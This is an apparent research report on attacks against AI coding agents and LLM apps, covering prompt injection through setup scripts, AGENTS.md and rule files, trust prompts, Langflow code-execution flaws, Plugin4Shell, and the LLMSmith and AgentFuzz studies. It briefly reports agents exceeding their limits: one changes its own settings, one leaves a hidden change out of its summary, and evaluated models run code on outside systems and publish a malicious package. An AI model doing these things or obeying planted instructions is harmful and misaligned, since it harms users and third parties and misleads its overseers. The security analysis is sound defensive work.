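1. The developer copies the repository and asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to get it running.
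2. Claude Code reads the setup notes and installs the packages that the project requires.
3. It tries to use the program, which stops with an error message. The message explains that the user has to run a setup command first.
4. Claude Code runs the setup command.
5. The command starts a script that looks up a setting in an online record. The attacker controls this record, and the script runs whatever text it gets back.
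6. The text is a command that connects the computer to the attacker, who now has an open shell with the developer's permissions.

If the attacker's record had contained the word `date`, the script would have run `date` instead, without any change to the repository. The developer saw only two lines in the terminal, a message that setup had begun and another that it had finished.

The payload arrives only when the script runs, so inspecting every file in the repository would not reveal it to a person, a scanner that looks for known malicious code, or Claude Code. The attacker can also change the online record at any time, so a project could be harmless during a review and hostile the next day without any change to its files.

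Hall and Engelbrecht go too far, however, when they write that the repository contained no malicious code. The script had an execution sink, and a careful reader could have seen that it ran text from outside, but not what that text would do. It is less clear whether this would have alarmed anyone, since many genuine installers also download something and run it.

A person who followed the same setup notes would have been attacked the same way. The agent makes the attack easier because it continues through each step, including recovering from the error, while the developer may be doing something else. Hall and Engelbrecht describe one successful chain and give no success rate, so their demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

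They call the attack an indirect prompt injection. It is unusual because the attacker's instructions hardly conflict with the user's. The attacker and the user both want the setup command to run, but only the attacker knows what it does. This makes the attack hard to prevent by training models to ignore suspicious requests. NVIDIA's researchers saw something similar with Cursor, an AI code editor. When they used a GitHub issue to try to make its agent run a command directly, Cursor's safeguards blocked the attempt. But the same agent installed a malicious package from a proposed code change, and the package ran the researchers' code during installation.

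0DIN recommends that agents show the user what a setup command will run, including the contents of any script it starts and anything the script fetches. This would have exposed the payload in the demonstration, provided the agent ran the same copy it had displayed. If the script fetched the text again, the attacker could return something else.

### An instruction file in a Downloads folder

0DIN's repository was a test, but in October 2026, Forever Security, a company that monitors coding agents, reported finding a hostile file on a customer's computer. The file was an AGENTS.md, a plain text file where developers give coding agents instructions for a project, such as which tools to use and how to run the tests. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains that agents treat these files as trusted by design. CLAUDE.md is the equivalent for Claude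 Code.

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes how Forever's software stopped a coding agent that was trying to install function-color, a malicious npm package. The researchers Gal Weizman and Omer Samet traced the instruction to install it to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent was working. The file was aimed at OpenAI's Codex and resembled ordinary engineering guidelines. npm has since removed the package, which belonged to a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years.

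The researchers then tried the file themselves. When they opened Codex in the Downloads folder and gave it any task, it changed its own settings and then installed the package. Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts. In most attempts, the researchers replaced the malware with a harmless program that opened a calculator. They ran the real package only once, in an isolated virtual machine. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions in other folders also ran the attacker's command.

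Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers had to write a different file, with instructions for it to send its requests through a server they controlled. Claude Code followed the instructions in about half of the tests. Each request included the user's login token, so the researchers could take over the account without running any code on the computer. In about a fifth of the tests, they could also run code within the same session.

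Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers assume a browser saved it from a compromised website. Common browsers can save a file to the Downloads folder without asking. According to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*, the news site Bleeping Computer checked a demonstration in which a web page delivered a harmless file this way. This shows only that a website could have planted the AGENTS.md file. The website and the attacker remain unidentified.

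Clubic reports that about half of Forever's customers at least sometimes start an agent in the Downloads folder, and that Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times. An agent that browses the web could also download the hostile file itself.

Weizman and Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as intended. They advise people not to start agents in Downloads and to read any instruction file that they didn't write. This is good advice, but the companies should do more. An agent could treat Downloads as untrusted by default, since its contents come mostly from the internet, and require a person's approval before changing settings that affect every other project. Neither change would stop the agent from following a genuine AGENTS.md in a developer's own project.

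### AIShellJack: 314 payloads in a rule file

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. Its test system, AIShellJack, puts hostile instructions in a coding rule file. Rule files serve much the same purpose as an AGENTS.md file, and developers often copy them from public collections.

The researchers wrote 314 payloads, based on an existing library of tests for security software. The payloads covered 70 techniques from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of what attackers do on a computer, such as searching for passwords or creating new user accounts. Most payloads described an action in neutral technical language and left the agent to work out the command. In each test, AIShellJack opened a real open-source project, added the rule file, asked the agent to tidy the code according to the rules, and recorded every command the agent ran.

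Liu and colleagues tested Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in version 1.102 of Microsoft's editor VS Code. With Cursor choosing the model automatically, the attacks succeeded in 66.9% to 84.1% of cases, depending on the project. The researchers compared editors and models on one of the five projects, written in TypeScript:

| Editor | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
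| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% (73.9% in another part of the paper) |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The same model was much easier to attack in Cursor than in Copilot, so the risk depends on the software around the model as well as the model. The paper doesn't establish which difference between the editors caused this.

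AIShellJack defined success generously. It split the expected command into parts and compared these with what the agent had run. An attack succeeded if at least 20% of the parts matched, or if any matching part did more than routine preparation. For example, if the expected command was `date --utc` and the agent ran only `date`, half of the parts would match and the attack would count as a success.

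To check this method, two researchers examined 339 of the 2,826 results by hand. They agreed with AIShellJack's classification in 99.1% of cases, so it rarely counted ordinary work as an attack. Of the successful attacks, 89.6% completed the intended action. If that share held for every project, counting only completed attacks would lower the highest success rate from 84% to about 75%.

The editors' settings also favoured the attacker. Liu and colleagues let both editors run any command without asking, which they describe as common among developers who want to work faster, so the rates don't apply to someone who checks each command. However, they made little effort to disguise the payloads, and a determined attacker could have tried many versions. They ran each test only once, so small differences between the rates may be due to chance.

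The user's request made little difference to whether attacks succeeded. In a smaller experiment with 20 payloads, five different requests led to between 15 and 19 successful attacks. The framing of the hostile instruction mattered far more, and two of the weaker versions succeeded once or not at all. This suggests that the models had some resistance to suspicious instructions, but an attacker could overcome it with better wording.

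The agents also worked out steps that the attacker had not spelled out. When the payload was a request for stored cloud credentials, Cursor first searched the whole disk, then narrowed the search to users' home folders and listed the contents of the folder where such credentials are usually kept. A conventional malicious script would have needed instructions for each step.

Removing the agent's terminal would not fully solve the problem. In another test, the researchers had Cursor write the commands into the project's source code. In 277 of 314 cases, the code contained parts of the payload, which could run when the developer started the program.

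### What newer measurements show

The editors and models in the study are now well over a year old. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, restates the 2025 results without testing newer versions. Its main addition is a survey of other ways hostile text can reach an agent, through source files, file names, connected services and chat messages. It also lists security flaws in Cursor, Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Windsurf from 2025 and 2026, and cites a Snyk study that found serious security problems in 13.4% of 3,984 skills, which are downloadable instructions that teach an agent a task.

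Some newer tests have produced attack success rates as high as AIShellJack's. Besides Forever's results with Codex and Claude Code, Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* describes an experiment in which attackers' instructions, disguised as a normal setup step, got agents to send sensitive data to an outside server in up to 85% of cases. That experiment measured leaked data, whereas Forever and AIShellJack measured whether agents executed commands. Because the files, tools and definitions of success all differ, the figures can't show whether agents are becoming safer, though they do show that the problem has outlasted the 2025 versions.

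The most realistic evidence comes from a study that involved no hostile instructions. Many websites publish llms.txt files, which help AI agents read the sites' contents. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers examined 8,265 of these files from 6,214 domains, including those of defence contractors and large technology companies. They found that 120 files pointed to software packages or web domains that nobody had registered. Possible causes include typing errors, renamed projects and names that a language model had invented.

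The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that contacted their server when installed. Within an hour, they received a signal from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. The packages also recorded which programs had started each installation. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, these records showed that coding agents were involved, including Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

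The BSI guide's non-existent packages exploit the same weakness, but here the code ran on real company networks. The study gives no success rate, because nobody knows how many agents read the files and installed nothing. It shows that an attacker may not need to write an injection if an agent will install whatever a trusted website names.

### Who is responsible for a trusted folder?

Before a coding agent starts work in a new folder, it usually asks whether the user trusts the contents. Companies disagree about how much responsibility the user takes on by saying yes.

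The clearest dispute concerns Wiz's *GhostApproval*, which the security company published on 8 July 2026. Wiz found that a hostile repository could lead six coding assistants to change files outside the project that the developer had opened. An attacker who can do this may be able to run code, as with the file-download function in Semantic Kernel. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports no evidence that anyone has used the flaw in a real attack. The six companies responded differently:

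| Company and product | Response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Q Developer | Released a fix on 27 May (CVE-2026-12958) |
| Google, Antigravity | Released a fix on 22 May |
| Cursor | Released a fix on 5 June (CVE-2026-50549) |
| Augment | Acknowledged the report on 24 February but had not announced a fix |
| Cognition, Windsurf | Acknowledged the report on 23 June but had not announced a fix |
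| Anthropic, Claude Code | Rejected the report on 15 February |

Anthropic replied that the attack was outside its threat model, the set of attacks that a product is meant to withstand. In its view, Claude Code had obtained permission twice, first when the user confirmed that they trusted the folder and again when they approved the edit.

Wiz accepts that this position is coherent but argues that consent means little if the user lacks the information to make a real decision. Tests by Wiz and the AI Now Institute found that approval steps were an unreliable safeguard. Wiz doesn't claim to have settled the question. It says most of the companies chose to treat the problem as a vulnerability and fix it, but only three of the six had released a fix by then.

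There is a good case for Anthropic's general principle, but it doesn't fit GhostApproval well. A developer who runs a malicious program can't reasonably blame the maker of the terminal, and a coding agent that refused to run a project's own code would be of little use. But GhostApproval changed files outside the trusted folder, and someone who trusts a project enough to work on it has not agreed to let it alter the rest of the computer. Amazon, Google and Cursor also addressed the problem without giving up their agents' main functions.

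Anthropic rejected the report, but Wiz found that Claude Code 2.1.173 and later warn users before this kind of edit. Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July that an internal review had led it to add the warning in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz sent its report. Wiz includes this statement in its article but also lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, without explaining the discrepancy.

In October, Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) described a flaw that allowed one file in a hostile project to read the rest of the disk. Forever Security had reported it to Anthropic and Microsoft, which both declined the report because the user had chosen to trust the project. But Anthropic accepted a report from another company, Noma Security, that arrived a day after Forever's. Weizman told Help Net Security that the trust prompt offers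 no protection, because an agent is unusable in an untrusted project and "everyone just hits 'Trust'".

A month later, the Korean news article *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송, 2026) described a problem similar to GhostApproval in Claude Code's VS Code extension. Anthropic closed the report of this problem as informational too, although it had already strengthened the command-line version.

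OpenAI made a different argument about an attack demonstrated by NVIDIA's researchers, who showed that a malicious software library could write an AGENTS.md file while Codex was preparing a project. The file led Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI concluded that this added little risk, because an attacker whose library is already part of the project can run code anyway. That is reasonable for a malicious library, although the false summary makes the damage harder to notice. The argument does not apply to the file in the Downloads folder, because that file is what gave the attacker a way to run code.

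If companies rely on the user's consent, the wording of the trust prompt matters. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) reports on tests by the security company Adversa AI. Claude Code asked, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" An earlier version had warned that the project could run code and offered to trust the folder with that feature switched off. Google's Gemini CLI listed the programs that the project would start, while GitHub's Copilot CLI showed only a general question. All four tools, including Cursor's, defaulted to yes.

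A developer has to answer this question before the agent has examined the project, and may have opened the agent to find out what the project does. In Adversa's tests, answering yes was enough to let the project's settings start a program with the developer's permissions. The program ran before the model had read anything, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented it.

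## Code execution in AI systems without prompt injection: Langflow and Plugin4Shell

Many attacks on AI software, like the one in Adversa's tests, never involve a model, and neither do most recorded flaws in such software. Attackers broke into servers running Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, by sending Python code to a web address that ran it. Plugin4Shell, a flaw disclosed in September 2026, let an attacker replace the code of a plugin that a coding agent's user had already installed.

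In 2026, AI models under evaluation also ran code on third parties' systems with no attacker involved. SC Media reported that OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 production machines at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. It also reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, and that the package ran on 15 systems in about an hour.

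### A server that runs its users' Python

Langflow is an open-source web application for building AI agents by connecting boxes on a screen. Each box is a component, such as a chat window or a language model, and the connected boxes form a flow. Users can edit the Python code behind every component.

Running code is therefore a normal feature of Langflow. In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, written for the security company Horizon3, Sunkavally (2025) writes that anyone with a login can run Python on the server and that Langflow has no sandbox by design. Sunkavally therefore considers four earlier vulnerability reports questionable, because they seemed to assume that the attacker already had a login or that the owner had switched logins off. Since the login was the trust boundary, a real vulnerability had to let an attacker bypass it.

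Sunkavally found one within minutes of opening the source code. Langflow had an endpoint, a web address where a server accepts requests from other programs, for checking the code that users write for their components. It did not require a login. The check worked like this:

1. The endpoint receives some Python code.
2. It breaks the code down into a tree and picks out the import statements and function definitions.
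3. It tries to import the modules that the code names.
4. It passes each function definition to `exec` to see whether Python accepts it.

The last step looks safe, because defining a function does not run the instructions inside it. But Python evaluates some parts of a definition immediately. A harmless example is:

```python
def report(day=date.today()):
    print(day)
```

The default value of `day` is today's date, which Python looks up as soon as it processes the definition, even if nothing ever calls `report`. An attacker could therefore run code during what was meant to be a check.

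MITRE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), the official record, classifies the weakness as missing authentication and gives it a severity score of 9.8. It lists every version before 1.3.0 as affected. Version 1.3.0 requires a login, so the server rejects requests from users who aren't logged in before they reach the check. Logged-in users can still run code this way, but Sunkavally notes that they could do so anyway.

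The check didn't need `exec`, because Python can compile code (translate it into a form ready to run) and report any syntax errors without running it. Langflow switched to this method after a later flaw in the same function, CVE-2026-0770, according to the security company Resecurity.

### What attackers installed in 2025

Sunkavally reported the flaw on 22 February 2025, and Langflow released the repaired version on 31 March. The CVE record followed on 7 April, and someone published a working exploit two days later. At that point more than 500 Langflow servers were reachable from the internet.

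The date of the first attack is unknown, but CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited on 5 May, four weeks after the CVE record. The Hacker News' *New Flodrix Botnet Variant* (2025) reports that the SANS Technology Institute had also detected attempts on its honeypots, decoy servers used to observe attackers.

Trend Micro's *Critical Langflow Vulnerability (CVE-2025-3248) Actively Exploited to Deliver Flodrix Botnet* describes one group of attackers, who probably began with a list of exposed Langflow servers. They used a public exploit to get in, then ran commands to learn about each machine, including one that displayed its environment variables. Finally, they downloaded a script that installed Flodrix. This malware adds a computer to a botnet, a group of machines that an attacker controls and can use to flood a target with traffic until it stops responding.

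In *Active Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2025), the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warned that attackers were exploiting the flaw to launch such denial-of-service attacks. Trend Micro's evidence is less conclusive, because in the case it analysed, the script started Flodrix with an invalid setting, so the malware contacted its control server and then deleted itself. Trend Micro thinks the attackers were probably surveying the servers to choose targets for later. Even after Flodrix was gone, an attacker who had read the environment variables might still have the server owner's keys.

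### The 2026 flaw: accepting a visitor's flow

The second flaw, CVE-2026-33017, affected an endpoint that was supposed to work without a login. Langflow users can share a flow so that other people can chat with it. When someone opens a shared flow, the endpoint should build the version stored in Langflow's database. NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) explains that a visitor could include their own flow in the request, and the server would use it instead of the stored one. The visitor's flow could contain Python, which Langflow passed to `exec` without a sandbox.

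The NVD record distinguishes this flaw from the 2025 one. Requiring a login fixed the earlier endpoint, but this one serves public flows, so a login would have defeated its purpose. The server instead needed to ignore any flow the visitor supplied.

Levin (2026), in *depthfirst Finds Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow*, demonstrated the attack on a flow that only repeated the user's input. The flow contained no language model, so the attack could not have relied on prompt injection. Levin had also locked the flow against changes, but the attack still worked because it supplied another flow instead of changing the stored one. Levin's code replaced Langflow's front page with a joke message.

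Levin adds that ordinary security scanners work poorly on Langflow because they flag every use of `eval`, and most of these uses are legitimate in a program meant to run its users' code. To find the flaw, someone had to trace which uses a visitor could reach without logging in.

Langflow fixed the problem in version 1.9.0. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-379* (2026) gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.8, the same as its predecessor, or 9.3 under the newer version of the scale.

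### Exploitation within 20 hours

The advisory for the second flaw appeared on 17 March 2026 at 20:05 UTC. Within hours, the cloud security company Sysdig put vulnerable Langflow servers online as honeypots, according to its report *CVE-2026-33017* (2026). The first attack on them came at 16:04 the next day, about 20 hours after the advisory.

Sysdig found no exploit code on GitHub at the time and concludes that the attackers worked from the advisory alone. But Levin had published an explanation of the flaw, with an outline of the exploit, on 10 February, so some attackers may have had five weeks to prepare. Sysdig set up its honeypots only after the advisory, so they can't show whether anyone attacked real servers earlier.

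Over 48 hours, the honeypots recorded attacks from six internet addresses. Four sent an identical test to see whether their code would run, and Sysdig thinks a single operator was probably behind them. The other two, which may also have belonged to one operator, listed files, searched for databases and copied settings that would normally include passwords and keys. One of these also tried to download and run another program, which Sysdig does not identify. Because the honeypots were decoys, the results show how quickly attackers moved but not how many real servers they compromised.

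Langflow servers are attractive targets because their owners often connect them to OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud services and company databases. An attacker who steals the keys to those services can use them without accessing Langflow again. MathGPT's exposed key posed the same danger.

CISA added the flaw to its list on 25 March and gave US government agencies until 8 April to address it. According to Sysdig, organisations take a median of about 20 days to install a patch, so many servers would have remained vulnerable long after the first attacks.

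### What a pinned plugin promises

A plugin for a coding agent can contain instructions for the model as well as programs. Users find plugins through marketplaces, catalogues that list where each plugin's code is stored. Red Hat (2026) warns that Claude Code plugins run outside any sandbox, with all the user's permissions.

Red Hat also explains that without pinning, a user who installs a plugin gets whatever is in its default branch, the main line of development, at that moment. The plugin's owner could pass a review with harmless code and replace it the next day.

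Pinning is meant to prevent this. Git, the version-tracking system that most software projects use, saves each version as a commit and identifies it by a hash, a 40-character string calculated from the commit's contents, so changed code gets a different hash. A marketplace can review one commit and record its hash, and the agent should then install exactly that version. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) notes that GitHub's documentation for Copilot described pinned plugins as immune to later branch changes.

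### How the wrong version got through

*Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, reports that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the pinned version but never verified what they received.

The flaw arises because Git lets people give a branch almost any name, including one that looks like a commit hash. If a name matches both a branch and a commit, Git opens the branch. An attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore name a branch of hostile code with the reviewed commit's hash. The agent would install the hostile code and report that it had installed the reviewed version.

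Gemini CLI had a variant of the same problem. It downloaded the correct commit but then referred to it by a standard Git label, and an attacker could give a branch the same name.

The repair is short. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains that the agent should look up the hash of the code it has actually installed and stop if it differs from the pin. In Python, the comparison might look like this:

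```python
if installed_commit != pinned_commit:
    raise ValueError("This is not the reviewed version")
```

Developers had known about the underlying behaviour for years. retroplasma (2020), in *When you call your branch the same name as a git hash*, reported it to GitLab in February 2020 and noted that GitHub already blocked such branch names. Tenable's *CVE-2022-2417* describes a later GitLab flaw that let people import projects containing such branches. It warns of supply-chain attacks on anyone who had pinned a commit. AIR demonstrated this kind of attack on coding agents four years later.

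### When the attack works

Plugin4Shell does not let an attacker take over any computer that has a coding agent. The attack needs the following conditions:

- The attacker controls the repository of a plugin that the victim installs or already has. The attacker may have written the plugin, stolen its maintainer's account or taken over an abandoned repository.
- The site that hosts the plugin permits branch names that look like hashes. GitHub does not, while Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers do. This condition doesn't apply to Gemini CLI, whose variant uses a different name.
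- The agent lacks the check on the installed version.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because a victim who already has the plugin may not need to do anything. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When a marketplace approves a new version and changes the pin, the agent fetches the plugin again, and the attacker can swap the code then.

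AIR built working demonstrations against all four agents. It cites its own earlier research to show that attackers can gain control of plugin repositories. In one experiment, AIR published a malicious skill that spread to more than 26,000 agents. Another study reported takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills, which 134,000 agents were using. Together, these findings make the whole attack chain credible. AIR concludes that they prove it, but these were separate exercises, and their agent counts are not counts of Plugin4Shell victims.

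AIR also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem. That claim is hard to reconcile with its own earlier work on hijacked skills, or with the attack on Cline seven months before. AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, which it says protected its customers, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the flaw as unprecedented. The technical finding doesn't depend on the claim, and it led two of the four vendors to change their software.

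### How the four vendors responded

AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and informed the vendors in June. Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September, when the position was as follows:

| Agent | Patch status | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR, but its release notes do not mention it |
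| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | OpenAI listed the new check in its public record of changes |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix | GitHub replied that its own site blocks branch names that look like hashes |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google is retiring the product and directs users to Antigravity |

GitHub's reply is a good answer for plugins stored on GitHub. But IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports the researchers' objection that Copilot also supports plugins from other sites. GitHub can't control branch names on those sites. A check inside Copilot would work wherever the plugin came from.

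AIR likewise argues that limiting marketplaces to plugins hosted on GitHub would exclude sites that the agents officially support and would not protect Gemini CLI.

Google's decision leaves existing copies of Gemini CLI vulnerable for as long as people use them. According to Help Net Security, Antigravity does not have the pinning system that the attack exploits. The lack of pinning rules out this attack, but it doesn't by itself make plugins safer, since pinning was supposed to stop plugin owners from changing the code after a review.

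Digital Matters found no CVE identifier for Plugin4Shell and no advisory from any of the vendors. Many companies rely on CVE records to decide what to update, so they could easily have missed the flaw. Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.179 listed improvements to scrolling and loading speed but did not mention that the update fixed a security problem.

### Which defences make a difference

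The two Langflow flaws and Plugin4Shell need different repairs, and none of these involves the model:

| Defence | Langflow, 2025 | Langflow, 2026 | Plugin4Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a login | Keeps strangers away from the code check | Unsuitable for a flow meant to be public | No effect, because the agent already works for a legitimate user |
| Verify what arrives | Check the syntax without running the code | Build only the stored flow | Compare the installed version with the pin |
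| Install the update | Version 1.3.0 or later | Version 1.9.0 or later | Possible for Claude Code and Codex |
| Train the model to resist injection | No effect | No effect | No effect on programs inside the plugin |

Model training doesn't affect the Langflow attacks because the server runs the Python it receives without calling a model. In Plugin4Shell, Git and the agent's installer select the wrong code. A swapped plugin could also contain hostile instructions, which a well-trained model might refuse to follow, but an attacker who can include a program in the plugin doesn't need them.

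Unlike prompt injection, these flaws can be fixed completely. The server can refuse every request without a valid login, and the agent can reject every plugin whose hash is wrong, no matter how the attacker words the attack. But users have to install the fixes, and attackers reached Sysdig's Langflow servers in less than a day. Sunkavally and Sysdig therefore also advise owners to keep Langflow off the open internet or put a separate login in front of it. Either precaution would have protected a server from strangers even before its owner knew about the flaws.

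Copilot users have no update to install. Digital Matters recommends that organisations check which repositories their pinned plugins come from and restrict who can add new plugin sources. A company could go further and allow only plugins hosted on GitHub, which would block the known attack on Copilot but also rule out plugins from other sites.

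## How common these flaws are: studies of frameworks, apps and vulnerability records

Researchers have searched popular frameworks for dangerous functions, attacked selected apps and agents, and sorted through public vulnerability records. They found many flaws in software that runs a model's output, but no study has measured what share of all LLM applications an attacker could take over.

### Tracing a path back from `exec`

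*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, by Liu, Deng and colleagues, presented LLMSmith in October 2024. The system looks for RCE flaws in frameworks and then tests apps built on them. Tong Liu, the lead researcher, also reported flaws in Vanna and PandasAI.

LangChain had more than 1,600 Python files, and a harmless-looking function could lead to `exec` through several others. LLMSmith therefore starts at the execution sink and works backwards:

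1. It searches the framework's files for the name of a sink, such as `exec` or `eval`.
2. In the files that contain the name, it works out which function calls the sink.
3. It looks for whatever calls that function, and repeats the search from there.
4. It stops at a function that the framework offers to app developers and that accepts a user's input.

In LangChain, this produced the following chain, shown here from the developer's end:

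```
create_csv_agent
  -> create_pandas_dataframe_agent
  -> AgentExecutor.from_agent_and_tools
  -> PythonAstREPLTool._run
  -> exec
```

A developer might use `create_csv_agent` to let visitors ask questions about a table. The agent comes with a tool for running Python, and the visitor's question can influence what the tool runs.

Working backwards is fast because LLMSmith analyses only the files that could belong to a chain. It took less than a minute for all 11 frameworks, whereas an existing tool that analysed whole projects produced nothing for LangChain after 24 hours. But a chain shows only which functions call each other, not whether a user can control what reaches the sink. The researchers checked this by hand and found that 44 of the 51 chains could run arbitrary code.

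Several chains can belong to the same flaw. The study reports 20 vulnerabilities in the 11 frameworks. Nineteen allowed RCE, and one let an attacker read and write files. Auto-GPT was the only framework with none, because it ran generated code in Docker containers. A prompt could trigger 17 of the vulnerabilities. The other three required a hostile file or a direct web request. One of those three was in Langflow's endpoint for checking code, which attackers exploited in 2025.

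### Telling real execution from an invented answer

The researchers then tested 51 web apps to see whether such flaws could be exploited in practice. They couldn't rely on an app's reply to tell whether it had run their code, because a language model can invent plausible output. One app returned text presented as lines 5 to 10 of a file. The text looked odd, and the developer confirmed that the app couldn't execute code.

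LLMSmith therefore sets three problems that a model would struggle to solve without running a program: a long calculation, a passage to decode, and the hash of a piece of text. A hash problem might look like this:

```python
import hashlib
print(hashlib.sha256(b"leap year").hexdigest())
```

The correct hash has 64 characters, so a model is extremely unlikely to guess it. An app passes if it solves at least two of the three problems, and 20 of the 51 apps passed. The test suited the models of the time, but a current model might solve the calculation and decoding problems by reasoning alone, so the hash is now the best evidence of the three that an app runs code.

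LLMSmith next prompted the app to run a simple system command. If that failed, it used wording that overrides the app's instructions, or code that gets around restrictions on Python. The attacks succeeded on 17 apps, 16 by RCE and one by SQL injection. Seven of the 16 apps ran the command without these techniques. The researchers could open a shell on the server for 14 apps, and gain full administrator rights on four of those.

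An attacker with that much control can also harm the app's other users. The researchers ran a copy of a real app on their own computer and altered it to record every API key that visitors typed in. The app otherwise worked normally, so a visitor would have had no reason to suspect anything.

### Why 17 of 51 is not a rate for all apps

The researchers looked for apps that were likely to be vulnerable. They searched GitHub for projects that called any of six LangChain, LlamaIndex and PandasAI functions they already knew to be dangerous. This gave them 453 projects, of which 24 had a suitable public website. To find closed-source apps, they took keywords from the descriptions of the open-source ones and searched app directories and social networks. After dropping apps that were broken, required payment or were hard to register for, they had 27.

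| | Open-source apps | Closed-source apps |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 24 | 27 |
| Attack succeeded | 14 | 3 |
| App crashed or malfunctioned | 7 | 6 |
| App could not run code | 1 | 9 |
| App ran code safely in the user's browser | 0 | 2 |
| Restricted prompts and other causes | 2 | 7 |

The overall result, one app in three, depends on the mix of open-source and closed-source apps tested. The rate was 58% for open-source apps and 11% for closed-source ones. Tong Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to their access to the source code, which helped them plan attacks. But how they chose the apps probably matters at least as much, since every open-source app called a dangerous function, while a third of the closed-source apps couldn't run code.

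Attacks succeeded against 14 of the 17 open-source apps that worked properly. So in 2023 and 2024, developers who put one of these functions on a public website usually made their apps exploitable.

### AgentFuzz: testing agents with ordinary requests

A year later, a team led by Fengyu Liu of Fudan University tested 20 popular open-source agents from GitHub without choosing them for a known flaw (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Make Agent Defeat Agent*). Each agent had a web service and more than 1,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. The team's tool, AgentFuzz, uses fuzzing, which means running a program on many varied inputs and watching for a dangerous result.

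Fuzzers traditionally make small random changes to files or other structured data. Random changes to a sentence mostly produce nonsense, so AgentFuzz uses a language model to write and revise its requests. One agent in the study had a document-search tool that passed text to `eval`, but only if the text contained a particular label. AgentFuzz deals with a case like this as follows:

1. It finds the sink and traces the functions that lead to it. Their names suggest what the tool does, so the model can write a request that should make the agent choose that tool.
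2. It sends the request and records which functions run. Requests score higher if they get closer to the sink or if the functions they trigger resemble the target in meaning.
3. It revises the most promising requests. If the agent chose the wrong tool, AgentFuzz changes the wording. If a condition in the code blocked the request, it works out what data would satisfy the condition, which here means adding the label.
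4. When a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts harmless code such as `print(1)` and checks that it arrives there.

AgentFuzz examined 828 places where the agents used a sink and reported 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of the 20 agents. The researchers confirmed by hand that all 34 were exploitable. Thirteen let an attacker run code and five let an attacker run system commands. Two more, both in AutoGPT, arose because it treated the model's answer as a template, which is text with gaps for a program to fill in. A template can contain expressions that the program evaluates, so `{{ 366 * 24 }}` becomes 8784. The remaining 14 flaws allowed SQL injection or let an attacker make the server send web requests of the attacker's choosing.

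Eleven of the 20 agents therefore had at least one flaw that led to code execution. This figure is better evidence of how common the problem is than LLMSmith's 17 of 51, because the researchers selected the agents for their popularity and web access. However, it applies only to well-known open-source agents from around 2024.

In 20 of the 34 cases, the attack worked without any wording meant to override the agent's instructions. The attacker could ask for an ordinary task and include the code as the data to work on. Some developers had relied on the prompt for protection. The prompt for TaskWeaver, a Microsoft agent, instructed the model to reject requests that posed a security risk, but the researchers bypassed that instruction.

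The team also ran LLMSmith on the same agents. It found 10 real flaws and produced 332 false alarms. In most of the false alarms, it had linked functions that never call each other, or flagged a sink that users can't influence or that the developer had protected. LLMSmith also missed 25 flaws, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because it missed 16 of them due to sinks it wasn't designed to look for.

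AgentFuzz misses flaws too. The researchers reviewed 83 of the places it had classified as safe and found one real flaw, which took two messages in the same conversation to trigger. If that proportion held for the rest, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws, although one case is too few for a firm estimate. AgentFuzz also found nothing in Vanna, whose chart code had a known exploitable flaw and no patched version.

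### Newer tools find more flaws in the same software

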